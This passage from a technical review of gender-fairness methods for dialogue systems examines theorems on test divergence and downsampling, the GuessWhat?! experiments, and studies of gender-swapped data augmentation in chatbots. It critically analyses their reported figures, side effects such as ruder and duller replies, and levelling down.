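Human dialogue is not always a good model to imitate, so the 2023 theory replaces ordinary human dialogues with an equitable goal, a collection of contexts and dialogues in which A is 1 exactly half the time and score parity holds. By Theorem 3.1, the system's parity gap is at most ε if the test is the scoring function itself and the test divergence from an equitable goal is at most ε/2.

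For the proof, let x be the average score of the human dialogues, which is the same for A = 0 and A = 1 because the goal has score parity. Let e₀ and e₁ be the system's average scores for A = 0 and A = 1.

1. The goal is balanced, so the test divergence is the mean of the average differences for A = 0 and for A = 1.
2. An average of absolute differences is never smaller than the absolute difference between the averages, so TD ≥ ½|e₀ − x| + ½|e₁ − x|.
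3. Going from e₀ to e₁ by way of x cannot be shorter than going directly, so |e₀ − e₁| ≤ 2 TD.

Suppose people make no errors, and the system errs on 10% of the pictures without a woman and 30% of those with one. The test divergence is 20%, so the theorem allows a gap of up to 40%, and the actual gap is 20%.

The converse of the theorem is false. A system that is wrong equally often with and without women has no parity gap, but its test divergence can still be as high as its error rate. Low test divergence is therefore a stricter requirement than a small parity gap.

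Theorem 3.1 supports augmentation. If the data is first adjusted to give the system an equitable goal, any method that makes the system imitate people more closely will also tend to make it fairer.

### When unbalanced data is enough

Theorem 3.2 shows that imitating ordinary, unbalanced human dialogues, without changing the data, can also lead to fair output under two assumptions about how those dialogues differ from the equitable goal.

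Context-awareness means that, given the same context, people in the real data talk the same way as people in the goal, so Pr(D | C) is the same in both. Sicilia and Alikhani find this plausible for correctness, because people who can see a female scientist will rarely call her "he". Context-awareness fails if the questioners assume that anyone in a surgeon's mask is a man. It also fails for scores such as politeness if people speak more harshly about a woman than about a man in the same context. A model trained by imitation then copies the harshness, however much data it has.

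Context-preservation means that Pr(C | A) is the same in both, so that women appear in the same kinds of pictures in the real data as in the goal, only less often. It fails if the real data shows women mostly in kitchens and the goal includes women on snowboards, since a system may have learned to use the kitchen as a sign that "she" is the right word. Sicilia and Alikhani give the example of a goal that protects Asian men and data in which the protected people are Asian women. (The theorem also requires that, once the context is known, the human dialogue, the system's dialogue and the attribute give no further information about one another.)

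Under these assumptions, the goal is simply the real data with different weights. Suppose a tenth of the real pictures involve a woman. In the goal half of them do, so each of these pictures becomes five times as common and every other picture becomes rarer. The average difference between the system and people therefore cannot grow by more than a factor of five. In general, if β is the share of the rarer value of A in the real data,

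TD on the goal ≤ TD on the real data / (2β)

The increase can be as large as the formula allows. Suppose people make no errors, and a system errs on 20% of women and on nobody else. Its average error is 2% on the real data, where women are 10% of cases, and 10% on the balanced goal, where they are half. A system can therefore imitate the data closely on average and still err often on a group that rarely appears in it.

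### What discarding data costs

A system learns from m dialogues, not from the whole distribution, and it may do better on those than on new ones. For one fixed setting of the parameters, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how often this matters. The chance that the average of m independent scores between 0 and 1 misses the true average by more than t is at most 2 exp(−2mt²). Training chooses among |Θ| possible settings, so the chance that any of them misses by more than t is at most |Θ| times as large. Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for t gives

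t = √((log |Θ| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

This is the data-efficiency term. With probability at least 1 − δ, the full bound is

2β × TD on the goal ≤ average difference on the m human dialogues + t

If downsampling leaves only a sixth of the dialogues, m becomes m/6 and t grows by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. Sicilia and Alikhani conclude from this that augmenting data for fairness can make learning less efficient and ultimately make the model worse.

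For real neural networks, the term t is too large to be useful. A network with ten million 32-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 320 million possible settings, so with 100,000 dialogues t comes to about 33, although test divergence can never exceed 1. The formula can suggest that less data is worse, but not how much worse.

It also doesn't settle whether downsampling is worse than leaving the data alone, because the factor of 1/(2β) applies to the unbalanced data. In GuessWhat?!, the downsampled data has equal numbers of pictures with women and with men, and is less than a sixth the size of the original. If downsampling kept every picture with a woman, those pictures made up less than a twelfth of the original data. Taking β as 1/12 makes 1/(2β) equal to 6.

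| Effect on the upper limit for test divergence | All data, unbalanced | Downsampled data |
|---|---|---|
| Factor on the difference from human dialogues | 6 | 1 |
| Factor on the data-efficiency term | 6 | 2.4 |

On these figures, the bound favours downsampling. In an appendix, Sicilia and Alikhani acknowledge the factor of 1/(2β) and call it "slightly larger" than the penalty for downsampling. That is true when the groups are nearly equal in size, but here the factor is 6, compared with 2.4 for downsampling, and it applies to both parts of the bound.

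They reply that downsampling also requires estimating β from the same data, and that balancing several attributes at once means discarding more of it. They calculate that if the penalty for estimating β is γ times the original data-efficiency term, downsampling does worse whenever β is greater than 1/(2γ²). However, estimating a single proportion involves no search among |Θ| settings, so on the simplest calculation γ is less than 1. The condition then requires β to be greater than one half, which is impossible because β is the rarer group's share.

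These results don't prove that downsampling is better, because both are only upper limits on error. A system trained on all the data may have an error far below its limit, so a looser limit doesn't imply a larger error. The appendix leaves the formal comparison to future work and calls the harm from augmentation a conjecture, which is fairer than the confident wording in the main text.

The argument hardly applies to gender swapping. Sicilia and Alikhani write that augmentation reduces the number of independent data points by creating dependencies between them, and cite a theorem from Ralaivola, Szafranski and Stempfel's *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* (2009). The theorem works by colouring the examples so that no two dependent ones share a colour. If this takes two colours, the examples count as half as many independent ones. Adding a swapped copy of each of m dialogues gives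 2m examples, and two colours are enough, one for the originals and one for the copies. The augmented data therefore counts as m independent examples, as many as before. (The theorem assumes that all the examples follow the same distribution, which is only roughly true of dialogues and their swapped copies.) Swapping may do harm in other ways, but unlike downsampling, it does not reduce the amount of independent data.

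### The game, the labels and the three systems

De Vries and colleagues introduced the game in *GuessWhat?!* (2016). The questioner asks only yes/no questions, then chooses from a list of objects in the picture. According to *Answerer in Questioner's Mind* (2018), the dataset contains 155,280 human games about 66,537 pictures, and the list usually has around eight objects. Sicilia and Alikhani trained systems to play the questioner, allowing up to eight questions per game, with another program as the answerer.

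They set A to 1 for women when every human dialogue about a picture used at least one of nine female words, and for men when every one used at least one of nine male words. The label therefore records whether people found the gender both visible and useful for the game. Each picture has only about 2.3 games, so agreement often means two or three pairs of players happened to use such a word.

They chose this scheme because it makes both assumptions of Theorem 3.2 hold. If the label is whatever people said, then what people said is correct. This is a reasonable way to test the rest of the theory, but the experiment cannot show whether people in ordinary dialogue data speak correctly given the context. The scheme is also not fully consistent, because when one pair of players used a female word and another did not, A is 0 and the first pair counts as having made an error.

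The experiment compares three systems:

- **CL**, or cooperative learning, is the baseline, an existing algorithm by Shekhar and colleagues. One network, the encoder, condenses the picture and the dialogue so far into numbers, and two others use these numbers to write the next question and to guess the object. After learning from human games, CL alternates between two exercises. In one, it plays new games against the automated answerer and adjusts the guesser and the encoder to guess correctly. In the other, it adjusts the question writer and the encoder to predict the questions that people asked.
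- **LEATHER** shares its name with the 2022 framework and changes one step of CL. Because both exercises adjust the same encoder, progress in guessing can spoil the questions. LEATHER therefore makes the guesser practise on human dialogues as well as on the system's own. It does nothing about gender balance.
- **DS** is LEATHER with downsampling. The human dialogues that it brings back into training come only from pictures with an agreed woman or an agreed man, in equal numbers.

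All three first learned from the full set of human games, for 100 passes through the data. Downsampling affected only the second stage, another 100 passes, so the experiment does not show what happens to a system trained on only a sixth of the data from the start.

### What the systems did

Sicilia and Alikhani measured the parity gaps and test divergences on test sets in which the attribute was present half the time. In the table, higher is better for correct guesses, variety of words, unique questions and judged correctness, and lower is better for everything else. All figures are on a scale of 0 to 100.

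| Measure | CL | LEATHER | DS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses | 55.9 | 56.9 | 58.0 |
| Variety of words | 10.7 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| Unique questions | 14.3 | 16.0 | 14.8 |
| Dialogues with a repeated question | 58.2 | 47.5 | 43.8 |
| Parity gap, women | 52.6 | 29.1 | 35.8 |
| Test divergence, women | 28.8 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Parity gap, men | 23.7 | 14.7 | 2.3 |
| Test divergence, men | 33.5 | 29.7 | 30.7 |
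| Judged correct, women | 52 | 68 | 66 |
| Judged correct, men | 72 | 64 | 66 |

DS did better than the CL baseline on eight of the ten measures. The exceptions are the test divergence for women, where the difference is 0.1, and the human judgements for men. But DS also includes LEATHER's extra training on human dialogues, which brought improvements over CL even without downsampling. The effect of downsampling is therefore the difference between LEATHER and DS.

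LEATHER did better than DS on six measures and worse on four. Sicilia and Alikhani write that DS did worse on all measures except the parity gap for men, but in their table DS also did better on correct guesses, repeated questions and judged correctness for men. They also write that LEATHER improved on CL across all measures, but judged correctness for men fell from 72% with CL to 64% with LEATHER.

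The main evidence that downsampling hurt fairness is therefore the parity gap for women, which was 6.7 points larger than under LEATHER. The gap for men was 12.4 points smaller. Judged correctness compares women with men most directly. It differed by 20 points in favour of men under CL, by 4 points in favour of women under LEATHER, and not at all under DS.

### Fewer errors or different ones

The parity gap and test divergence together give the error rates for pictures with and without the attribute. Because the labelling scheme treats the human dialogues as free of errors, apart from the unresolved issue mentioned above, the divergence is the mean of the two rates and the gap is the difference between them. Adding half the gap to the divergence gives the higher rate, and subtracting it gives the lower one. For CL and women, these are 28.8 + 26.3 = 55.1% and 28.8 − 26.3 = 2.5%.

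| Approximate error rate | CL | LEATHER | DS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, higher rate | 55.1% | 41.8% | 46.8% |
| Women, lower rate | 2.5% | 12.7% | 11.0% |
| Men, higher rate | 45.4% | 37.1% | 31.9% |
| Men, lower rate | 21.7% | 22.4% | 29.6% |

CL tended towards male words, so its 55.1% is presumably the share of pictures with women in which it never used a female word, and its 2.5% the share of other pictures in which it wrongly used one. LEATHER seems to have missed fewer women than CL but to have wrongly mentioned women five times as often. Its parity gap for women was 23.5 points smaller than CL's, but its average error was only 1.6 points lower, so most of the improvement in parity came from moving errors from pictures with women to pictures without them.

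Downsampling did the same for men. One of the two error rates fell and the other rose until both were about 30%. The resulting gap of 2.3 points looks like the best fairness result in the experiment, but the average error for men was slightly higher than LEATHER's. Users are unlikely to consider a system successful if it is wrong about everybody three times in ten, even though it nearly has equal correctness by this definition.

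In the same figures, no gap exceeds twice the test divergence, as Theorem 3.1 requires, but the limits are loose. For DS and men, the limit is 61.4 points and the actual gap is 2.3. Sicilia and Alikhani suggest using test divergence to rank systems by fairness. It correctly ranks LEATHER above CL for both genders, but it also ranks LEATHER above DS for men, although DS has the smaller gap.

### How much the experiment can bear

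Repeating the experiment might not reproduce the differences between LEATHER and DS. Sicilia and Alikhani averaged the share of correct guesses over three random seeds (training runs from different starting points), but the fairness results come from one seed. A single run can't show whether a difference of 6.7 points is large compared with the usual variation between runs.

In the human evaluation, two annotators each judged only 50 dialogues per system. The percentages are all even numbers, which suggests that each is based on 50 judgements. If so, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, and LEATHER's lead over DS for women, 68% to 66%, is a difference of one judgement. Even the rise from 52% to 68% could be due to chance.

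DS's lead in correct guesses is also uncertain. The table gives results after the last pass through the data, and its first four measures for CL and LEATHER repeat the last-pass figures from the 2022 paper. In that paper, Sicilia and Alikhani reported that LEATHER reached 58.4% at its best pass, slightly above DS's 58.0%. All three systems play poorly. People succeed in 84.4% of games, and *Guessing State Tracking for Visual Dialogue* (2020) reported a system that reached 83.3%. The behavior of these three systems may therefore not carry over to stronger ones.

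A more basic problem is that DS changed three things at once. It equalised women and men, discarded more than five sixths of the human dialogues used in the second stage, and removed every picture without an agreed woman or man. According to the theory, any harm comes from the loss of data. This could be tested by training another system on a random sixth of the data with the original imbalance. If that system did as badly as DS on the gap for women, the loss of data would be the likely cause, and if it did worse, balancing would have helped. Sicilia and Alikhani did not run this comparison.

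The missing pictures may also explain the errors. In the downsampled data, every picture not counted as showing a woman shows a man. The test data also includes street scenes and plates of food, where neither "he" nor "she" is needed, so the second stage gave DS few examples where gender should be left out. The downsampling itself therefore violates context-preservation, which could increase errors even with plenty of data. A gentler version could keep pictures without people and remove only the surplus pictures of men.

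### Related theory for classifiers

No one appears to have published a replication of the experiment or a direct reply to it. The closest later work is on classifiers, which choose a label rather than write text. That work is more mathematically rigorous than the argument about dialogue, but it applies to conversation only by analogy.

The most direct challenge to the idea that discarding data is wasteful came a year earlier, in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto, 2022). The paper studies a classifier that trains on many examples of one label and few of the other, and then faces equal numbers of both. It proves that in the worst case, any method's excess error over the best possible classifier is at least a constant divided by the cube root of the number of minority examples. This bound doesn't depend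 on the number of majority examples, because even someone who knew everything about the majority would still be unsure where the minority was more likely. A simple classifier trained on downsampled data achieves the same rate, and no method can achieve a better one in the worst case.

Chatterji and colleagues also collected results on standard benchmarks, measured by accuracy on the group that a classifier handles worst. On photographs of celebrities, downsampling discarded 97% of the data and reached 85.6%, compared with 86.9% for the best method. On bird pictures, it did slightly better than the other methods. But on MultiNLI, a language task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, it reached 68.9%, compared with 78.0% for the best method.

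The mathematics allows for such exceptions. When the groups differ in their inputs but follow the same rule, majority examples help if the two groups overlap enough. Dialogue probably has a lot of overlap, since a game about a man in a red hat teaches a system how to ask about anyone's hat, though much less about when to say "she". If this is right, downsampling a dialogue dataset mainly reduces general language skill, and earlier training on the full data can supply some of that skill, as it did in the guessing game.

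Balancing can fail even with enough data. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) studies joint balancing, which goes beyond equalising group sizes by weighting each example so that the label and the group become statistically independent. In the invented example of 100 doctors, after downsampling, 10% of the remarks about men and 50% of those about women were still about looks. Joint balancing would give each remark on a woman's looks a weight of 0.36 and each remark on a man's looks a weight of 1.8, so that remarks on looks made up 18% of the weighted total for each group.

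They tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits with a strip of coloured noise at the top. The task was to tell low digits from high ones, and in the training data the colour almost determined the answer. Accuracy on the worst-off combination of colour and digit was 38% after ordinary training and 84% after balancing. When they added a small cross whose position was also related to the digit, but balanced only for colour, accuracy on the worst-off group was 56%. In another version, the colour depended jointly on the digit and the group in a way that balancing could not separate, and accuracy on the worst-off group was zero.

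The cross has counterparts in conversation. A dataset may have equal numbers of male and female doctors, equally often praised for their skill, but show most of the women treating children. A system can then use the setting as a substitute for gender. Schrouff and colleagues proved that balancing differs from removing an unwanted influence from the process that produced the data, because balancing can create new dependencies between previously unrelated variables. It can therefore interfere with other remedies. When they predicted how helpful readers would find Amazon reviews, a penalty on group differences worked well with the original data and less well after balancing.

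Adding examples instead of discarding them avoids the loss of data but brings its own errors. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, analysed a classifier trained on real examples plus artificial ones, with enough of the latter to make every combination of group and label equally common. Their measure is the difference between the groups in how often the classifier recognises a true case. Under their assumptions, balancing narrows this gap by at least

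(benefit of removing the imbalance) − C√ε

where ε measures how far the artificial examples differ from real ones and C is a constant. Because of the square root, small flaws can matter a good deal: an ε of 0.01 enters the formula as 0.1. This is a worst-case limit, but it gives some theoretical support to the suspicion that poor counterfactuals can cancel the benefit of augmentation.

Even perfect artificial examples may not close the gap, because balancing makes the groups equally common without making them alike. If female surgeons describe their work differently from male surgeons, a single rule for recognising surgeons may still miss more of the women. Artificial examples also can't replace real ones. Ma and colleagues showed that the number of real examples determines how fast the classifier approaches its ideal balanced version, and that no procedure can do substantially better in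 general.

Their simulations also show that the gap can be a misleading measure. They held each group at 3,000 training examples and reduced the positive examples in one group from 1,500 to 30. Without augmentation, the gap grew at first, then shrank as the imbalance became extreme, because by then the classifier was failing to recognise positive cases in both groups. Full balancing kept the gap much smaller over most of the range, but its results became unstable when only a few dozen real positive examples remained.

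## Experiments on chit-chat models with gender-swapped messages

CDA avoids the loss of data that worried Sicilia and Alikhani. A model that imitated the original and swapped dialogues perfectly would reply offensively at the same rate to messages about either gender, and that rate would fall between the two original rates. Liu and colleagues made three comparisons to test CDA on chit-chat models, one in *Does Gender Matter?* and one on each of two datasets in *Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning*. Only the comparison in *Does Gender Matter?* came close to the predicted result.

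### How the test works

Liu and colleagues trained one model on ordinary dialogues and another, with the same settings, on the same dialogues plus their gender-swapped copies. They then sent pairs of original and gender-swapped messages to both models. A classifier marked each reply as offensive or inoffensive, and a program called Vader rated its sentiment from −1 to 1. Such ratings are unreliable for short texts, so they counted only replies above 0.8 as positive and only those below −0.8 as negative. A third tool counted career words and family words in each reply.

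The word lists are rough. *Detecting and Mitigating Bias in Natural Languages* (Liu, 2022), a doctoral dissertation that covers both papers, gives them in full. The family list includes "marriage" and "parent", but also "house", "date" and "guest". One of the papers quotes "I'm sure he's going to be a great guest" as a friendly reply to a message about a man, but the reply counts as containing a family word because of "guest".

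A Z-test then estimates whether a gap could be due to chance:

z = (m_A − m_B) / √((s_A² + s_B²) / n)

Here m_A and m_B are the average scores for the male and female halves of the pairs, s_A² and s_B² are the variances of those scores, and n is the number of pairs. If z is above about 1.96 or below about −1.96, the p-value is below 0.05, and Liu and colleagues count the model as unfair on that measure. The z value is −26.6 for the gap in the untreated model's offensive replies, measured on 300,000 pairs.

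The test has two weaknesses. It treats the two halves of a pair as unrelated, which makes it too conservative when a model tends to answer both halves alike. More seriously, it accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of test messages, not for the differences between training runs that also made the guessing-game results uncertain.

### Fewer insults but also less praise

*Does Gender Matter?* used an LSTM, an older kind of neural network. Adding swapped copies expanded the training set from 2,580,433 Twitter dialogues to 4,197,883. This means 63% of the dialogues got a copy, which is a lot for gendered words alone. The total may also include copies in which Liu and colleagues swapped standard English words with African American English ones, such as "this" and "dis", because they report only one size for the augmented data.

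| Measure | Untreated, male | Untreated, female | Relative gap | CDA, male | CDA, female | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies | 36.8% | 40.1% | −9.1% | 35.8% | 37.3% | −4.3% |
| Positive replies | 2.62% | 2.53% | +3.4% | 1.89% | 1.70% | +10.1% |
| Negative replies | 0.71% | 1.15% | −60.9% | 0.64% | 0.63% | +1.6% |
| Career words per 1,000 replies | 3.4 | 3.0 | +11.8% | 0.1 | 0.2 | −42.9% |
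| Family words per 1,000 replies | 21.6 | 35.1 | −62.5% | 2.7 | 2.9 | −5.1% |

CDA worked best on negative replies. They became rarer for both genders, and the gender gap nearly disappeared. Offensive replies also became slightly rarer for both, and their gender gap fell from 3.3 to 1.5 percentage points.

Fairness worsened for positive replies. Their rate fell by 28% for male messages and by 33% for female ones, and the absolute gap roughly doubled, from 0.09 to 0.19 percentage points. The lower rates therefore don't fully explain the wider relative gap. The absolute gap is still small in practice, at about 570 replies out of 300,000.

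Liu and colleagues write that the remaining differences are no longer statistically significant. This is true of their results for race and three of the five gender measures, but the gaps in offensive and positive replies still have p-values below 0.00001.

The gender gaps in career and family words shrank, but career words fell by more than 90% for both genders, so the model had apparently almost stopped talking about work. Swapping "he" and "she" cannot explain that drop, because it leaves words like "engineer" and "salary" in place, and the augmented data should contain about as many career words per dialogue as the original. The untreated model also had little career bias to remove, since its gap was not significant (p = 0.21).

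### The second test, on Twitter and Reddit

The later paper used the same Twitter training set and added 500,000 dialogues from a Reddit forum about movies. This time Liu and colleagues included CDA as a baseline for their new method. They used 30,000 swapped pairs for each dataset.

They also tested word-embedding regularisation, introduced in their earlier paper. This adds a training penalty that grows with the distance between the embeddings of paired words like "he" and "she". If the penalty makes the two embeddings identical, the model can't distinguish the two messages in a gender-swapped pair and has to give both the same reply.

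Their new method, Debiased-Chat, is designed to keep reasonable gender differences and remove the rest. One network learns to separate a sentence's harmless gender features from everything else in it. The dialogue model then trains against two classifiers that predict the gender of the person under discussion from the model's replies. The model is rewarded when the harmless features reveal the gender and penalised when the other features do. Training stops only once the model passes a fairness test on gender-swapped pairs.

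In the next table, Distinct-1 is the number of different words in a model's replies as a percentage of the total number of words. A higher figure means more varied wording.

| Dataset and model | Offensive, male | Offensive, female | Career words per 1,000 replies, male | Career words per 1,000 replies, female | Distinct-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, untreated | 17.5% | 22.3% | 13.6 | 1.9 | 0.760 |
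| Twitter, CDA | 30.8% | 32.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.376 |
| Twitter, regularisation | 24.1% | 24.1% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.516 |
| Twitter, Debiased-Chat | 12.8% | 13.3% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.961 |
| Reddit, untreated | 21.3% | 27.3% | 202 | 138 | 0.158 |
| Reddit, CDA | 38.3% | 52.9% | 321 | 797 | 0.106 |
| Reddit, regularisation | 48.1% | 48.1% | 402 | 402 | 0.227 |
| Reddit, Debiased-Chat | 17.4% | 17.8% | 150 | 113 | 0.344 |

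On Twitter, CDA narrowed the gap in offensive replies from 4.8 points to 1.3, but offensive replies became much more common for both genders. It also closed most of the gap in positive replies, but by lowering the rate for both genders, from 12.2% to 3.0% for male messages and from 4.6% to 2.8% for female messages. Negative replies were the only measure that clearly improved for female messages, falling from 1.87% to 0.54%, while the rate for male messages rose from 0.37% to 0.59%.

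The Reddit result is the worst for CDA in these papers. More than half of the replies to female messages were offensive, roughly twice the original rate, and the gap between the genders widened from 6.0 to 14.6 points. CDA also over-corrected the career-word gap. The untreated model used more career words in replies about men, but the augmented model used about two and a half times as many in replies about women.

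Liu and colleagues describe CDA's performance as "not stable" and note that it sometimes amplifies the bias. That is a fair reading of their figures, but they were comparing CDA with their own method, Debiased-Chat. Debiased-Chat started from the fully trained original model, used a different training algorithm, and kept training until it passed a fairness test. CDA had no such stopping rule, and there is no sign that anyone tuned its settings.

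Debiased-Chat's own results are imperfect too. On Twitter, it still gave significantly more positive replies to male messages (3.3% against 2.9%, p = 0.008). On Reddit, its career-word gap counts as fair, with a p-value of 0.216. But a gap of 150 words against 113 per 1,000 replies, over 30,000 pairs, would be highly significant if no reply contained more than one or two career words. Either a few replies repeated a career word dozens of times, or the p-value is wrong.

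### Large percentages from a handful of words

The most alarming percentage for CDA on Twitter is the relative gap in career words, which is −149.3%, compared with 85.8% without treatment. The underlying rates of 0.07 and 0.17 career words per 1,000 replies correspond to two and five words per 30,000 replies. These counts give a relative gap of (2 − 5)/2 = −150%, which differs slightly from the reported figure because of rounding.

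The p-value of 0.491 shows how those seven words were distributed. The formula above gives exactly this value if one reply to a female message contained four career words and three other replies contained one each. Without that repetitive reply, the count would have been two for men and one for women, and the relative gap would have been +50%.

Several other figures have the same problem. The +30% gap in negative replies on Reddit after CDA comes from three replies against two. Debiased-Chat produced no family words for male messages on Reddit and one for female messages, so calculating the relative gap would require dividing by zero, and the paper leaves it blank.

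The largest percentage in either paper is the family-word gap on Reddit after CDA, −1,137.7%. It is based on 5 words for men and 62 for women, compared with 11 and 23 before treatment. Although these words are rare, the gap is significant and did widen. Still, "57 more words in 30,000 replies" gives a better idea of its size than the percentage does.

Relative gaps can also understate a change. For offensive replies on Reddit, the relative gap grew by about a third, from 28.0% to 38.1%, while the absolute gap grew to almost two and a half times its original size. The relative gap grew less because it is the absolute gap divided by the male rate, which also rose.

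Significance tests don't solve the problem, because their results depend on the number of test pairs. After CDA, the gap in positive replies on Twitter was 0.19 points in the first paper and 0.17 points in the second. The p-value was below 0.00001 in the first and 0.208 in the second, so by the papers' own rule the first model is unfair and the second is not. Nearly all of the difference in p-values arises because the first paper used 300,000 test pairs and the second used 30,000. The rates for each gender, with raw counts where those are small, would have been more informative than either the percentages or the p-values.

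### Levelling down

On Reddit, word-embedding regularisation gives the same rate of offensive replies to male and female messages, 48.057%. The untreated model's rates were 21.3% for male messages and 27.3% for female ones. The regularised model is the fairest in the experiment under a strict test of equal treatment when gender is swapped, but it produces offensive replies about twice as often as the untreated model.

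Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, where a system reaches equality by making every group worse off or by lowering the better-treated groups to the level of the worst. They write about classifiers, with examples such as cancer screening, where equal detection rates don't help patients if the program misses more cancers in every group. They trace the problem to measuring fairness only as a gap between groups, which gives a method the same credit for harming one group as for helping the other.

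They object most to harm that does nothing for the disadvantaged group. Some methods have to reduce accuracy for one group to improve results for another, which can be justified. That justification doesn't apply to offensive replies after CDA on Twitter, because the rate for female messages also rose, by almost 10 points. On Reddit, CDA made results worse for both genders and didn't make them equal.

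It is less obvious who is harmed in the chatbot case than in cancer screening. More offensive replies to "male messages" affect the men mentioned and whoever is typing, man or woman. If anything, this strengthens the objection, since users who send either kind of message now have a ruder chatbot.

Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend "levelling up" with minimum standards that a system must meet for every group. For a chatbot, that could mean a ceiling on the rate of offensive replies. If the ceiling were the untreated model's rate for male messages (17.5% on Twitter and 21.3% on Reddit), Debiased-Chat would stay under it for both genders on both datasets, while CDA and regularisation would exceed it in every case. Ranking the methods only by the gap between genders would put regularisation first.

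### The loss of variety

*Does Gender Matter?* reports how varied the untreated models' wording was but omits this measure from its tests of CDA. The second paper includes it. On Twitter, CDA halved the score for single words (Distinct-1), from 0.760 to 0.376, and reduced the score for word pairs even more, from 2.904 to 1.278. On Reddit the scores fell less, from 0.158 to 0.106 for single words and from 0.514 to 0.302 for pairs. These scores come from the ordinary test dialogues, so the loss isn't confined to messages about gender.

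The models had a vocabulary of 30,000 words. If replies averaged ten words, then at these percentages the untreated Twitter model used about 790 different words in its 10,405 test replies, and the CDA model used about 390. On Reddit, the untreated model would have used about 130 and the CDA model about 90.

However, Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022) showed in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* that Distinct-1 penalises long replies, because words repeat more as a text gets longer. If the CDA model's replies were twice as long as the original model's, it could have used just as many different words and still scored half as much. The paper on Debiased-Chat gives no reply lengths, so this remains possible. Liu, Sabour and colleagues' corrected version divides the number of different words by the number expected in a text of that length if every word were equally likely. In a comparison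 of ten dialogue methods on everyday conversations, its rank correlation with people's rankings was 0.62, compared with 0.42 for the original.

The sample replies suggest that the CDA model did lose variety, although there are only two pairs. When someone complained that "he" or "she" wasn't cooking, the untreated model called the man "a real one" and the woman "a bitch". The CDA model answered both messages with "I'm not sure what you mean by that." When the message was about a sick boy or a sick girl, it answered both with "I'm so sorry. I'm so sorry." These replies are fair, and the second is kind, but they are so generic that a longer conversation would be dull.

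The model trained with regularisation also gave identical replies to the messages about the boy and the girl, but they were not equally correct. Both replies were "I don't think she is", which uses the wrong pronoun for the boy.

Debiased-Chat did vary its replies by gender, but not always sensibly. Its reply about the sick boy was "He is a very handsome man", and its reply about the sick girl called her a beautiful woman twice. Liu and colleagues present "handsome" and "beautiful" as unbiased gender features. A reader may be more struck that the model responded to a child's illness with a remark on looks, a problem its high score for variety does not reflect.

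### Why the replies may have become ruder and duller

Liu and colleagues did not test any explanation for these side effects, so what follows is a set of hypotheses.

One possible explanation is that CDA made the models, which already tended to give generic replies, use a few stock phrases even more often. Errors in the swapped text may contribute by making the next words harder to predict, which may lead a model to produce the safest wording. This would explain the identical replies, the small vocabulary and the disappearance of career words on Twitter.

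Stock replies could also explain the rise in offensive ones, which is otherwise puzzling because CDA adds no new insults to the data. If a model answers a third of all messages with the same sentence and the classifier flags it, all of those replies count as offensive and the offence rate jumps. If the classifier doesn't flag it, the rate drops. The career words on Reddit fit this explanation. Replies about women contain 0.8 career words on average, which is hard to imagine in normal conversation, even on a forum about movies, but could easily come from a stock phrase containing "office" or "company".

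The same hypothesis can explain the wider gap on Reddit. The swapped data gives a model little basis for treating men and women differently. But if the model uses the same few replies most of the time, a small remaining difference in how it handles "he" and "she" may be enough for it to answer male messages with one reply and female messages with another. The direction of the gap would then be largely due to chance, and a second training run might reverse it. The tiny p-values are not evidence against this, since they only account for the choice of test messages.

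Levelling down describes several of the results well, but it is a less convincing explanation for them. A method naturally levels down when it trains directly for equality and nothing in the training protects quality. CDA still trains the model to predict human replies, not to treat the genders equally, so nothing in it rewards a rise in offensive replies to male messages. Levelling down is a better explanation for regularisation, because the penalty rewards similarity between the genders whatever the quality of the replies.

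Finally, the models may have become ruder and duller because of other changes to their training, not because of the gender swapping. In the first experiment, CDA gave the model 63% more examples than the untreated one and gave extra weight to dialogues with gendered words. Either change could alter a model's behaviour. A fair comparison would include a third model, trained on the original data plus exact copies of the dialogues that CDA swapped, but neither paper has one. If that model also became ruder and duller, the swapping would not be the cause.

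### Two baselines for the same kind of model

The untreated models in the two papers behaved differently, even though both were three-layer LSTMs of the same size, trained with the same algorithm and learning rate on the same 2,580,433 Twitter dialogues. This difference makes the training explanation more plausible.

| Offensive replies on Twitter | Male messages | Female messages |
|---|---|---|
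| Untreated, *Does Gender Matter?* | 36.8% | 40.1% |
| Untreated, Debiased-Chat paper | 17.5% | 22.3% |
| CDA, *Does Gender Matter?* | 35.8% | 37.3% |
| CDA, Debiased-Chat paper | 30.8% | 32.1% |

The two CDA models differ by only about 5 points, while the two untreated models differ by 18 or 19. CDA therefore seems to have either slightly reduced offensive replies on Twitter or sharply increased them, depending mostly on which untreated model it is compared with. The difference between the untreated models is also larger than any effect of CDA on offensive replies in the Twitter experiments.

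Some of this may come from the test messages, which the first paper took from a separate collection of 2.4 million Twitter dialogues. Differences in how the programs chose words for their replies, or chance in training, could also contribute. The claim that CDA makes a Twitter chatbot more offensive rests on a single comparison, which the other paper contradicts. No second experiment has tested the Reddit result.

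The narrower gap on Twitter is more robust. The starting gaps in the two papers were very different, but CDA reduced the relative gap to just over 4% in both. Anyone citing these experiments in favour of CDA can reasonably point to this result, as long as they also mention the quality of the replies.

All of these models are now outdated. An LSTM with a working vocabulary of a few hundred words has little in common with a current assistant, which learned from vastly more text and is far less likely to get stuck repeating one phrase. The experiments show that equal scores can accompany worse replies, but the rates of offensive language they measured provide almost no evidence about systems in use today.

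An independent test of CDA would help. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Dialogue Generation* (Lau, 2021), a master's dissertation at Cambridge, describes CDA but does not test it, because retraining a system on so much extra data would have needed more computing power than was available. Lau worked with Blender, a chatbot whose underlying model had learned from 1.5 billion Reddit comments, and instead used fine-tuning and changes to how the finished model picks its words. The computing power required is a serious obstacle to CDA in its original form, and it becomes more serious as models grow.

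## Experiments with collected dialogues, scrambled names and human judges

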